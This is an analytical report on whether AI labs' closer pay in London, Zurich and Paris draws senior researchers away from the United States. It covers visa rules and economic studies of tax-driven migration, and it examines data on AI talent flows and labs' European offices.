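An American offer is worth little to a researcher who can't get permission to work in the United States. The best-known route is the H-1B visa, but most employers must first be selected in a yearly lottery for 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Employers register in March for jobs that start in October, so a researcher who receives an offer in April may have to wait about 18 months. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) proposed giving higher-paid jobs a better chance, and the change took effect for the 2026 lottery. This should improve a senior researcher's odds, though selection still isn't guaranteed.

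In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers coming from abroad. The government can't currently collect it. A federal judge struck the fee down on 8 June 2026 as a tax Congress had never authorised, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). Trump still extended the fee order in September for another year. At that time, appeals were pending from both the government and the US Chamber of Commerce, which had lost a separate challenge to the fee, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026).

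Even if the government wins, the fee won't apply to H-1B workers who change employers, or to most people who switch from another visa inside the United States, as Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) explains. An Indian researcher could move from OpenAI to Anthropic without triggering it, while a lab that hired the same person from DeepMind in London would have to pay. The fee is also small for a frontier lab, at 2.5 per cent of a $4 million package over four years, but for a university hiring a postdoc on $50,000 it would equal two years' salary. Employers paid it for more than 700 approved petitions, according to the administration.

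The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every petition that goes through the lottery, including those for foreign students already in the country. Universities would be exempt, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026). In October the department also proposed fees of $70,000 and $30,000 for the two stages of work permission that foreign graduates can use before an H-1B, according to the law firm Jackson Hertogs. If all these proposals became law, the fees for a foreign graduate of Stanford who used both stages and then an H-1B would total $203,265.

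Many senior researchers can avoid the lottery and the fee with an O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability. The employer has to show evidence such as major awards, influential publications or experience judging other people's research. High pay counts too, so a generous offer strengthens the application. But the visa for an O-1 holder's spouse doesn't allow them to work, and the lost income could cost a couple more than any tax difference between San Francisco and London.

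Permanent residence, the "green card", is harder to get for people born in some countries because US law limits the share that can go to people born in any one country, usually regardless of their citizenship. People born in India have waited more than a decade in the main category for those with advanced degrees. The category for extraordinary ability is faster, but people born in India or China have also had to wait several years in it. A British citizen born in Delhi would normally wait with the Indian applicants, while a British colleague born in Leeds might not have to wait at all.

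A foreign researcher's right to stay usually depends on an employer's sponsorship. That makes it risky to resign and found a company, as several former DeepMind and Meta researchers have done. An Iranian researcher in Zurich may also have no American offer to bargain with, because the United States suspended most visas for Iranian citizens in June 2025.

### Getting into Britain, France and Switzerland

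Britain's Global Talent visa suits senior researchers well. An approved body, such as the Royal Society, usually has to endorse the applicant, but the visa has no quota and doesn't require a job offer. The holder can change employers or start a company without permission. A five-year visa costs around £6,000, mostly for access to the National Health Service. Researchers who don't get an endorsement can still come if an employer sponsors them for a Skilled Worker visa, and frontier labs pay far more than the minimum salary that visa requires.

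France's talent permit lasts up to four years and has no quota. Employees normally need a contract and must earn more than a threshold that any frontier lab salary would exceed. The permit also gives their spouses the right to work, an advantage over the American O-1.

Switzerland pays best after tax, but it can be the hardest of the three European countries to enter. It admits about 8,500 workers a year from outside the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), which includes Switzerland and Norway, and has a separate quota of 3,500 for Britons. The employer normally has to show that it couldn't find a suitable person in Switzerland, the EU or the rest of EFTA. A lab could probably show this for someone who has run a large pre-training job, but less easily for a junior engineer. The rules are looser for foreign graduates of Swiss universities whose work is of special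 scientific or economic interest.

| Researcher's citizenship | San Francisco | London | Zurich | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | No visa | Visa | Permit within quota | Permit |
| British | Visa | No visa | Permit within the British quota | Permit |
| French | Visa | Visa | Free movement | No visa |
| Indian | Visa, then often a long wait for a green card | Visa | Permit within quota | Permit |

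Nationality can matter more than differences in pay. A French researcher who moved from London to Zurich could keep about $54,000 a year more from the same package, with only simple paperwork. An Indian colleague would need a permit subject to a quota, and might be better off in London even at lower pay, because a Global Talent visa can lead to permanent residence in as little as three years.

A job in Europe can also lead to one in the United States. After a year at a lab's foreign office, an employee may qualify for an L-1 visa, which lets companies transfer managers and specialists to their American offices without the lottery used for H-1B visas. A lab that fails to get someone an H-1B can employ them in London and move them to San Francisco later. By then the researcher may prefer to stay, especially if the move would bring no raise after tax.

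## Does higher pay move top researchers between places?

The closest evidence on whether higher pay moves top researchers comes from tax changes, because no lab has tested this by paying similar researchers different amounts in different countries. Governments have often changed how much tax high earners pay, and economists have followed inventors, scientists, footballers and other well-paid people through these changes. Higher take-home pay usually brought more foreigners to a country, but it had much less effect on whether people stayed in their home country.

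### Who is close enough to moving

For their study of top inventors, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015), in *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, used a simple model of how a person chooses where to live:

value of a place = take-home pay there + what everything else about it is worth to that person

"Everything else" includes family, language, distance from home and how well the local work suits the person. Each person picks the place with the highest total.

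After tax, a single researcher keeps about $531,000 of a $1 million package in San Francisco and $546,000 in London. If a lab gives its London staff only half as many shares, the London figure falls to $413,000, and a researcher would choose London only if living there was worth at least $118,000 a year more to them than living in San Francisco. If the lab then starts giving London staff the full number of shares, a researcher would choose London unless living in San Francisco was worth over $15,000 a year more to them.

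A larger grant in London changes the decision only for researchers who would have turned down the old offer but would accept the new one. Someone who would give up $200,000 a year to live in London was already there, and someone who would give up $50,000 to live in California will stay in California. So the effect of a raise depends on how many researchers are close to indifferent between the two places, which nobody can tell from the pay figures.

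The model assumes that moving involves no expense or disruption, so people decide again every year where to work. A researcher in Palo Alto with children at school and a partner who works nearby would need a bigger difference in pay to move than the model implies. Someone choosing a first job after a doctorate might need very little.

### Measuring the response

The migration elasticity describes how strongly people respond:

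migration elasticity = percentage change in the number of people working in a place ÷ percentage change in take-home pay there

Suppose 500 senior researchers work in a city and take-home pay there rises by 20 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.1, their number grows by 2 per cent, or 10 people. If it is 1, their number grows by 20 per cent, or 100 people.

Tax changes are better evidence of how strongly pay affects where researchers work than comparisons of pay and headcounts between cities, which are unreliable. San Francisco has high pay and many AI researchers, but the pay may be high because the labs there want so many of them. A tax change alters take-home pay without any employer having decided to hire more people. Cutting a tax rate from 60 to 50 per cent lets someone keep 50 cents of each dollar instead of 40, which is like a 25 per cent raise.

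Simple comparisons of tax rates can mislead too. *Taxation and Migration* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2020), a review of the research, compared 25 European countries and the United States. Countries with lower top tax rates did not have more high-earning foreigners. Belgium, Luxembourg and the United States had a larger share of them than Poland or Romania, despite taxing high earners more. Differences in jobs and living conditions can hide the effect of take-home pay, so the better studies look for people whose taxes changed while little else did.

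### Top inventors

Patents list their inventors' addresses. Akcigit and colleagues used the addresses in American patent records from 1977 to 2000 to follow inventors in eight countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Switzerland. They ranked inventors by how often later patents cited their work. The top 1 per cent averaged 1,019 lifetime citations, while the median inventor had 11.

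A government that cuts taxes may also spend more on research or loosen its visa rules. To allow for this, the economists compared the top 1 per cent of inventors with slightly less successful ones in the same country and year. Both groups faced the same policies, but the top group was more likely to pay the top tax rate.

"Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors" estimates how the number of top inventors in a country responds to the share of income they keep after tax. The elasticity is about 1 for foreign inventors and 0.03 for domestic ones, so a typical country that cut its top tax rate from 60 to 50 per cent would attract 26 per cent more top foreign inventors and keep 1 per cent more of its own. Using inventors ranked between the top 5 and top 10 per cent as the comparison group lowers the foreign estimate to 0.63, but some of them probably paid the top rate too, which would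 make the effect look too small.

The results differ by country. The table shows estimates for 2000, with the predicted effect of cutting each country's top rate by ten percentage points.

| Country | Elasticity, own inventors | Elasticity, foreign inventors | Extra own inventors | Extra foreign inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.003 | 0.97 | 0.1% | 18.3% |
| Britain | 0.37 | 1.23 | 8.1% | 27.1% |
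| France | 0.12 | 1.23 | 4.4% | 43.5% |
| Switzerland | 0.18 | 1.23 | 4.1% | 27.9% |

France would gain the most foreigners from a ten-point tax cut because its top earners kept the least after tax, so the cut would raise their take-home pay the most. Of the eight countries, Britain had the highest elasticity for its own inventors, and the route between Britain and the United States was one of the two busiest in the data. If AI researchers resemble these inventors, higher pay in London could keep some British researchers who would otherwise leave. Higher pay in San Francisco would keep almost no additional Americans there, since nearly all of them stay anyway.

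The American tax reform of 1986 cut the top federal rate from 50 to 28 per cent. Growth in the number of top foreign inventors in the United States then rose from 6.8 to 16.4 per cent a year. Among foreign inventors ranked between the top 10 and top 25 per cent, growth slowed slightly, from 12.7 to 11.3 per cent. The implied elasticity for the top group is about 3, far above the main estimate. But one reform in one country is weaker evidence than the whole dataset, and other factors may have made the late 1980s an especially good time for star inventors to be in America.

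Pay can move people only if they are free to go. Akcigit and colleagues used names to identify inventors of Russian origin, few of whom could leave the Soviet Union before it collapsed. Until 1991, the top 1 per cent of these inventors were no more common in countries with low top tax rates. Afterwards they were more common there, with an elasticity of about 1.2. An Iranian researcher who cannot get an American visa today is in a similar position to the inventors who could not leave the Soviet Union.

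### Why foreigners respond more

An elasticity of 1 for foreigners and 0.03 for people at home seems to suggest that foreigners care far more about money. They may not. In the model, the response of any one person is

elasticity = sensitivity to pay × (1 − chance of living there already)

A top inventor's estimated sensitivity to pay is about 1.24. Two inventors with this same sensitivity can have very different elasticities, depending on how likely they already are to live in a country. Someone with a 97 per cent chance of living in their home country has an elasticity of 0.04, because a raise can't make them much more likely to be there, while someone with a 5 per cent chance of living in a given foreign country has an elasticity of 1.18.

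The large percentage increases for foreigners also start from small numbers, as Kleven and colleagues point out in their review. Suppose that 450 of the 500 researchers in the earlier example are in their home country and 50 are foreigners. A 20 per cent rise in take-home pay would add about three home-country researchers and ten foreigners, so the total would grow by less than 3 per cent. If half of the 500 were foreigners, the same raise would add more than 50 people. The share of foreigners in a city's research workforce can therefore matter as much as the size of the raise.

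The estimate also depends on who counts as a foreigner. American patent records don't give an inventor's nationality, so Akcigit and colleagues treated the country where each person first appeared in the data as their home country. Someone who grew up in India and first patented in California would count as American, although they may have fewer ties to California than a person born there. Many AI researchers in the United States fit that description, and they may be easier to attract to Europe than the 0.003 figure suggests.

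### Footballers and high earners in Denmark

It is easy to see where footballers work and how good they are. *Taxation and International Migration of Superstars* (Kleven, Landais and Saez, 2013) studied players in 14 European countries from 1985 onwards. The elasticity was about 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for players in their home country, similar to the pattern for inventors.

Low taxes also attracted better players, who took places from weaker ones, and tax breaks for foreigners pushed out local players. This is not surprising, because a team can field only 11 people. A lab can create another post, but if recruits from abroad took computing power away from existing staff, some of those staff might leave, and the city would gain fewer researchers than its labs had hired from abroad.

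Footballers are probably more mobile than most skilled workers, because they earn most of their lifetime income in a few years and the game is the same in every country. Training a large model also takes much the same skills in London as in San Francisco, but a researcher can expect a longer career and so has less reason to move for the best offer each year.

Denmark provides the cleanest test. In 1992 it introduced a tax scheme, backdated to contracts signed from June 1991, for foreigners who earned more than about 99 per cent of people in the country. They paid a flat 30 per cent for up to three years, while ordinary taxpayers on such incomes paid an average of around 55 per cent. *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners* (Kleven, Landais and colleagues, 2013) compared foreigners who earned enough to qualify with those who earned slightly too little.

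The number of foreigners earning above the threshold and the number earning just below it had grown at the same rate throughout the 1980s. After the scheme began, the number above doubled relative to the number just below, mostly within five years. The economists estimated the elasticity at between 1.5 and 2. They found no gap just below the threshold, as there would have been if people had simply negotiated raises to get over it.

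Four details of the Danish study affect how far it applies to AI researchers:

- The scheme also covered foreign researchers, whatever they earned, but the study left them out. Using patent data, Akcigit and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.7 for foreign inventors in Denmark. That may be too low, because the data included inventors at every income.
- Sport and entertainment responded far more than other work. The number of qualifying foreigners rose more than fivefold there and less than twofold in all other industries, according to the 2020 review.
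- Most people did not stay long. The average stay was 2.3 years, and only a quarter remained after their three years of low tax.
- Employers kept part of the benefit. Pay before tax fell by 5 to 10 per cent for foreigners who qualified, compared with those who didn't.

Danes who had lived abroad for at least three years could use the scheme too, but it did not bring them back. The economists also found no increase in the number of high-earning Danes arriving each year, so small starting numbers can't fully explain this. A lab that wants to bring European researchers home from California may need to offer something besides money. However, Denmark in the 1990s had no equivalent of a frontier lab's office, and some of those Danes may have had no suitable job to return to.

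### Scientists who moved between American states

Moving from California to Texas requires no visa and no new language, so people should respond more to pay within the United States than between countries. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) studied moves between states by "star scientists", the 5 per cent of inventors with the most patents over the previous ten years. Using data from 1977 to 2010, they compared changes in the tax difference between each pair of states with changes in the number of stars who moved from one to the other.

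Their main estimate is that if after-tax income in a state rises by 1 per cent relative to another, the flow of scientists towards it rises by 1.8 per cent. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as the elasticities above. The number of scientists living in the state grows by only 0.4 per cent a year, though it keeps growing until relative taxes change again. By this estimate, New York gained about three star scientists a year after it cut its top tax rate from 7.5 to 6.85 per cent in 2006. After ten years that would be 30 people, or 2.6 per cent of its total. A study that looked only at the first year or two of equal pay in London could easily miss such a gradual effect.

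Moretti and Wilson found that scientists employed by companies moved in response to personal taxes, but academic scientists did not. They suggest that academics care more about colleagues and prestige. Senior researchers at frontier labs work for companies, but many trained as academics and still care about publishing, so they could fall between the two groups.

Employers also affect where researchers move. Companies with laboratories in several states shifted scientists towards states that cut corporate taxes, but not towards states that cut personal taxes. This suggests that scientists who moved for lower personal taxes mostly did so by changing employer. Between countries, Akcigit and colleagues found that employees of multinationals were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, perhaps because a large company can help with visas and offer a job in the new country. However, inventors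 were less sensitive to a country's tax rate if their employer did much of its research there.

If a lab does most of its research at its San Francisco headquarters, staff there have a professional reason to stay even when its London office pays the same. Equal pay might move more people once the London office is large enough to run its own major projects.

### The pull of a large cluster

Researchers might also stay in San Francisco because they do better work there. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) followed 109,846 inventors and found that those who moved to a city with many others in their field then produced more and better patents. The paper also reports that the ten largest computer science clusters in the United States contain 69 per cent of the field's inventors.

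The estimated effect is modest for any one person. A cluster 10 per cent larger was associated with about 0.7 per cent more patents per inventor. If the relationship held over large differences, an inventor in a cluster ten times the size would produce about 17 per cent more. That could still decide the choice for someone with equal offers in San Francisco and Zurich, especially early in a career, when a few good results can lead to much higher pay later.

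It is no longer clear that large clusters make inventors more productive. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Wiebe 2026), a comment on Moretti's article, identified two serious errors. Moretti tried to show that inventors became more productive because they moved, but the statistical model did not use the change in cluster size that came with the move. When Wiebe corrected this, the effect disappeared.

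The second error was in a test meant to rule out other causes, such as local subsidies that attract inventors and also help them produce more. Because of a coding mistake, the program sometimes subtracted one city's figures from another's instead of tracking each city over time. With the mistake corrected, the result was no longer statistically significant.

Inventors in large clusters patent more, which Wiebe doesn't dispute, but this may be because ambitious people choose large clusters. The corrected results don't prove that clusters have no effect, because the data may record moves that never happened, and such errors would hide a real benefit. Wiebe also reports in the post *Moretti replication published in AER* that patents from larger clusters are of lower quality when the citation figures are handled properly, the reverse of Moretti's finding.

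One piece of Moretti's evidence does not appear in Wiebe's list of ten problems. When the photography company Kodak declined after 1996, the technology cluster around it in Rochester, New York, shrank. Moretti found that inventors in the city who worked for other companies suffered too, according to Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019). The example is telling, but it comes from a single city that was losing its main employer, which could have hurt local inventors in many ways.

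Inventors who move between the European Union and the United States also seem to become more productive. They produced 33 per cent more patents a year after moving, according to *A Galt’s Gulch for Talent* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution that summarises Prato's *The Global Race for Talent* (2025). Their former collaborators at home produced 16 per cent more. The movers' increase could come from better colleagues or equipment, but people also tend to move when their careers are already going well.

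For AI researchers, the company may matter more than the city. Someone at a lab's London office can use the same code and computing power as a colleague in San Francisco and read the results of the same experiments. But they miss informal contact with people at other labs and the chance to change jobs without moving house. A researcher who falls out with a manager in Zurich may have only one or two other labs to try, while one in San Francisco has many. Having that choice is valuable to researchers even if working near other labs doesn't make anyone more productive.

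### What AI researchers say they want

The best-known survey of these motives is now old. In 2019 Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Skilled and Mobile* (2021). The United States was the most popular destination, followed by Britain, Canada, Switzerland and France. Professional opportunities were the most common influence on where people would move. Lifestyle and culture came next, then the political climate and personal relationships. Just under half said a country's immigration policies were important to them.

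"Professional opportunities" could include a better salary as well as better colleagues, so the answers don't show how much pay matters by itself. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the pay packages Meta offered in 2025, so people who put lifestyle ahead of money in 2019 were probably not turning down several million dollars a year.

Politics may have become more important since then. In March 2025 the journal *Nature* asked its readers in the United States whether they were considering leaving because of the Trump administration's disruption of science. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 scientists who replied said yes. But worried people were more likely to answer, considering a move is much easier than making one, and few respondents would have been AI researchers at private companies.

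### From tax cuts to job offers

A tax cut raises take-home pay at every employer in a country, but a pay offer comes from only one employer, which matters a lot in a city with several labs. Suppose Anthropic raises its London pay by 20 per cent and DeepMind does not. DeepMind's London researchers could benefit most easily, because they could switch employers and keep their homes, schools and friends. Anthropic's London office would grow, but the number of researchers in the city might not change. If every lab in London raised its pay by 20 per cent, nobody would gain by switching between them, and the effect on the city would be much more like that of a tax cut.

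The elasticities are therefore of little use for predicting how well a single lab can recruit. They are better suited to predicting what happens when a whole city's pay rises relative to another's. But they come from raises of a few per cent to perhaps 75 per cent, in data that end between 2000 and 2010. An engineer who leaves a London start-up for a frontier lab could triple their salary, and nobody knows whether an elasticity of 1 still applies to a change that large.

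The response to higher pay may also depend on income. Akcigit and colleagues assume that a given percentage raise matters equally to everyone, so going from $1 million to $1.2 million is as attractive as going from $100,000 to $120,000. Someone who already saves most of their income may care less about the extra $200,000 than about living closer to their parents. If so, the elasticity would be lower for senior researchers than for inventors on ordinary salaries.

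Groups of well-paid people vary a great deal in how readily they move for higher pay. The 2020 review lists an elasticity of 0.1 for millionaires moving between American states and 2 for the richest residents of Obwalden, a small Swiss canton. Kleven and colleagues warn against applying an estimate from one group or country to another. Foreign inventors are probably the best match for senior AI researchers, so an elasticity of around 1 is a reasonable starting point for researchers who live abroad or expect to.

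Equal pay in London and San Francisco would remove one reason for a researcher in London to leave for California. An American in San Francisco could move to London without taking a pay cut, but would still need another reason to go. Closer pay should therefore reduce departures from Europe sooner, and by more, than it increases arrivals from the United States.

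## Where do senior AI researchers work, and has closer pay changed it?

If closer pay affects where senior researchers work, fewer of them should be leaving Europe for the United States, more should be coming back, and American labs should be hiring more of them in London, Zurich and Paris. There are signs of all three among AI workers in general. But moves to the United States began falling in 2022, before most of the known cases of matched pay, and no study separates the effect of pay from other changes since then.

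Anthropic's salaries in London and San Francisco were already equal by mid-2025, so the steep rises of 2026 should have moved people mainly from other London employers to Anthropic. Migration data can't capture those moves.

### Fewer people are moving to the United States

*Research and Development* (2026), a summary from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. However, the chart behind this claim shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures and can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if 400 people arrive in one month and 75 leave, the net gain is 325. If 200 arrive in a later month and 174 leave, the net gain is 26, a fall of 92 per cent, although arrivals have only halved.

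The arrivals and departures in this example are invented, but the net gains are close to the real ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the average monthly gain at 324.6 people at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. The figures come from Zeki Data and cover people outside China who have produced AI research, datasets or models. More than 220,000 of them live in the United States, so most have never worked at a frontier lab.

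The next table multiplies the monthly averages for 2025 by 12.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Net gain in a year | Net gain per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 312 | 1.4 |
| Britain | 34,370 | 62 | 1.8 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 3 | 0.3 |
| France | 18,820 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | −0.6 |

Relative to its size, Britain gained slightly more people than the United States. Closer pay could have that effect, but the figure covers arrivals from all countries, so the 62 people might have come mostly from India or Germany. Switzerland gained only three people, though the first evidence of American-level salaries at Anthropic's Zurich office dates from 2026, after these data end.

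The timing is a bigger problem for the pay explanation. America's net gain began to shrink in late 2022, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain*. Anthropic did not register its British company until January 2023, so its London salaries can't have started the decline. Layoffs at large American technology companies at the time seem a likelier cause.

For the first time in years, more AI workers are moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction, according to *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) by Interface, a German think tank. Its data come largely from public professional profiles and run to September 2025. Interface also reports that, among American workers who changed jobs, the share who took one abroad rose from just under 3 per cent in 2021 to nearly 6 per cent in 2025.

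Senior researchers are a tiny part of this group. The data cover 1.6 million AI professionals, the least specialised of whom work in non-technical roles (Desmarais, 2026, *Which European countries are attracting the world's top AI talent?*). The destinations don't fit the pay explanation well either. American technology workers are increasingly choosing the Netherlands, where no lab is known to match its San Francisco salaries. The Netherlands does offer tax breaks to foreign recruits, and Interface thinks American visa policy may be pushing people abroad.

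In *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025), the consultancy BCG found almost the opposite for highly skilled workers in all fields. The American share of the market rose by 2.4 percentage points in the year to August 2025, while the number of people moving between countries fell by 8.5 per cent. Both findings could be right, because a country can attract a larger share of a shrinking number of movers while more of its own residents leave.

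In June 2026 BCG reported that Britain had lost ground in every group it tracks, including AI specialists, while France had gained in every group. Britain's losses are little evidence against lab pay being the main influence, because BCG tracks 221 million people and a few hundred very well-paid jobs in London can't noticeably change its totals.

### Where leading researchers work

A better sample of leading researchers comes from NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026), covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 people who had papers at the 2025 conference. Ma and Yang used the country of each person's undergraduate degree as a guide to origin and compared it with where the person worked.

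The share of sampled authors working in the United States fell from 46 per cent in 2022 to 34 per cent in 2025, while China's share rose from 27 to 41 per cent. Europe accounted for little of this shift. Almost all of China's increase came from authors who had Chinese undergraduate degrees and worked in China, who rose from 26 to 39 per cent of the sample. Over the same period, the share of authors with Chinese undergraduate degrees rose from 46 to 57 per cent, and the proportion of them working in China rose from 57 to 69 per cent.

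Europe has become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022, but it still loses many of its graduates. Of the authors with European undergraduate degrees, 60 per cent worked in Europe, compared with 89 per cent for the United States. The Carnegie study also reports that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers "in 2025". This figure is the number of authors who worked there minus the number who had studied there as undergraduates, so it includes people who moved decades ago.

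Conference papers are also becoming a worse guide to who works at the labs. In 2022 Google had more of these authors than any other institution, but by 2025 Peking University had overtaken it. Chinese universities have grown, but stricter publication rules at the labs could also explain the change. A researcher who left a European university for a lab's London office and stopped publishing would drop out of the sample, even though London had gained a senior researcher.

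People settled in a country seldom leave quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) tracked Chinese-origin researchers who presented at NeurIPS in 2019 and were working in the United States at the time. According to The Economist, 87 per cent were still there six years later. On average, about 2.3 per cent left each year, even though relations between the two countries were poor and China's AI industry was booming. If Europeans in California are equally settled, doubling that rate would still bring back fewer than 5 per cent of them each year.

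Moves between companies could be more informative, since closer pay might change who hires people as well as where they live. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) uses about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to compare Europe, the United States and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. Its rankings of the leading companies in each region cover only 2022, so it describes the market before the recent bidding began.

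The study also can't show moves between European and American employers, because Li and colleagues assigned each company to a region by its headquarters and kept only moves within the same region. Someone who left DeepMind in London for Microsoft in London would count as part of the American network, because both parent companies are American. A researcher who left a French company for Google would not appear.

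In 2022, before the labs expanded in Europe, the main companies hiring for AI in the United States included Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The top five in Europe were the consultancies Accenture and Capgemini, followed by Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen. Europeans who wanted to work for a leading technology company often had to join an American one, at home or abroad.

### London's offices are filling a gap between space and staff

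AI companies leased 565,000 square feet of office space in London in the first four months of 2026, up from 211,000 in all of 2025 and 130,000 in 2024, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. Anthropic's new offices have room for 800 people, about four times its London staff at the time. Google is moving teams into an 11-storey building in King's Cross, and the coding-tool maker Cursor has announced a London headquarters.

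Office space reflects companies' plans, and some desks may stay empty for years, but staff numbers have also grown quickly. Anthropic had around 75 people in London, Dublin and Zurich combined in April 2025, according to Tech.eu's *US AI firm Anthropic beefs up European presence, creating 100-plus new roles* (2025). A year later it had more than 200 in London alone.

Much of this growth would probably have happened without closer pay, because Anthropic was growing almost everywhere and needed staff near its new customers. In November 2025 Anthropic said its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had tripled in a year. It then announced 200 more jobs in Dublin, in sales, engineering and finance, which it linked to demand from business customers. Its annualised revenue in the region had risen elevenfold in a year, according to IDA Ireland's *Anthropic announces 200 new jobs in Ireland*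 (2026).

OpenAI's plan to make London its largest research hub outside the United States is more relevant, since those jobs don't have to be near customers. The company said it chose London for Britain's "unique concentration of world-class talent" and culture of collaboration between disciplines, according to the law firm CMS's *London calling* (2026). The lack of any mention of pay means little, since a company wouldn't normally announce that it was choosing a city because it had raised salaries there.

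A lab chooses its pay and its locations together, so it is hard to tell whether higher pay causes an office to grow. A lab may expand in London because it finds that American salaries attract researchers there. Or it may expand there because DeepMind's staff live in the city, and then offer American salaries to fill hundreds of posts. In both cases, high pay and a growing office would appear at about the same time.

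### How Zurich's lab offices grew out of one Google team

In Zurich, the researchers arrived before the offices opened. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai et al., 2021) is a paper on how image-recognition models improve as they get larger. It lists all four authors, Xiaohua Zhai, Alexander Kolesnikov, Neil Houlsby and Lucas Beyer, as members of Google's Brain team in Zurich. Google later merged that team into Google DeepMind.

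In late 2024 Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai left DeepMind and opened an office for OpenAI in Zurich, where they already worked. Early in 2025 Anthropic opened a Zurich office under Houlsby. Within a few months, two American labs had set up in the city around former members of a single Google team. Neither lab had to persuade these researchers to move to Switzerland, and OpenAI's three recruits could join without leaving.

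Meta hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai about half a year later, during its 2025 recruitment campaign. Beyer denied receiving a $100 million signing bonus and said he would stay in Zurich, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team*. The article does not say where Kolesnikov and Zhai would work. Meta already had AI researchers in Zurich, so it could employ Beyer there without opening a new office.

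Beyer worked for three of the largest AI competitors without leaving Zurich, so migration statistics would not show his moves. Pay may well have influenced both changes of employer, but the terms of the offers are not public, and pay did not bring him to the city. The case does show how weak a new office can be when it depends on a few friends. OpenAI gained a research site by hiring three people, but all three founders of the site later left.

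Anthropic now seems to be planning something larger. It has rented about 2,500 square metres in a former post office in central Zurich, enough for around 150 desks, according to Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026). The widely reported figure of 150 jobs seems to come from this estimate. Anthropic declined to comment on the lease, according to Ticinonews' *Anthropic investe a Zurigo?* (2026), and the building should be ready in the first half of 2027.

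About 20 people say on LinkedIn that they work on AI development for Anthropic in Zurich, and roughly half of them joined between about May and November 2026. Anthropic had begun advertising salaries of up to CHF 680,000 there in April, so the timing fits a pay effect better than anything in the national data does. But the number is very small, and it is unclear how many of the roughly ten new hires moved to Zurich and how many, like Houlsby, already worked there for Google.

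Office rent is unlikely to limit the number of recruits. The estimated CHF 2 million a year is about CHF 13,000 a desk, less than 5 per cent of the lowest salary in Anthropic's Zurich band. Finding 130 more qualified people will be much harder. Apple and Meta have also rented new offices in the city and will recruit some people from the same places.

### Paris has grown its own labs

Paris has kept researchers largely through companies they founded. Mistral's founders came from Meta and DeepMind. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left to start AMI Labs, a Paris company that works on models of the physical world. Researchers who want to do ambitious work in the city can join these companies instead of taking an American salary in London or California, and early shares could eventually be worth more than that salary.

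The American labs have done less to build up research in Paris. Anthropic's office there is mainly commercial, and Meta's may soon shrink. OpenAI had offices in Paris, London, Dublin and Brussels before it opened one in Zurich, according to Entrepreneur Loop's *Anthropic Hires Ex-Google AI Expert to Lead New Swiss Office*. But it put its new research team in Zurich, where the three people it wanted already lived.

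It is unclear whether France is gaining or losing AI workers overall. BCG reports gains, but Interface found that France had dropped significantly in its national ranking and was struggling to keep people. Provisional French figures cited by Interface show that long-term visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9 per cent in 2025, while visas in the category that includes scientists barely changed, rising by 1.4 per cent. The salaried-worker category includes many people outside technology, so the category that includes scientists is probably the better guide to researchers.

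### Visas, politics and family

American politics has pushed some researchers out of the country, regardless of pay in Europe. *Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that new physics PhDs left the United States in 2025 at the highest rate in 30 years. It also describes Halley Froehlich, who studies how climate change affects seafood and moved to Finland after delays to federal grants. No frontier AI lab was recruiting Froehlich, so AI salaries played no part in the move.

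Private labs don't depend on federal grants, so their American staff have less reason to leave than academics do. But a German researcher in California may still worry about renewing a visa, and someone finishing a doctorate in London may doubt they will get one. An offer of American pay in London is more useful to both, because they can avoid the visa problem without earning less. Visa policy and closer pay can reinforce each other, and adding up their separate effects would leave out this interaction.

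Existing clusters of AI workers also attract more of them. Li and colleagues found that a European company that had already hired twice as many AI workers as another went on to attract slightly more than twice as many new ones. London, where DeepMind is based, had a similar advantage over most European cities long before anyone matched San Francisco salaries. The Next Web reports that London has more AI companies with at least 50 employees than San Francisco. But if that count covers only the city of San Francisco, it leaves out Google and Meta, which have their headquarters further south.

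The United States remains the main destination for people who leave Britain. *Global brain drain and gain in high-potential student mobility* (Prama, Danforth and Dodds, 2026) used LinkedIn data on graduates of ranked universities who had moved abroad. Of those who left Britain for one of its 20 most popular destinations, 28.9 per cent went to the United States, far more than to any other country. The data cover graduates in all subjects, but many of the same things attract AI researchers, including the large number of employers and the use of English.

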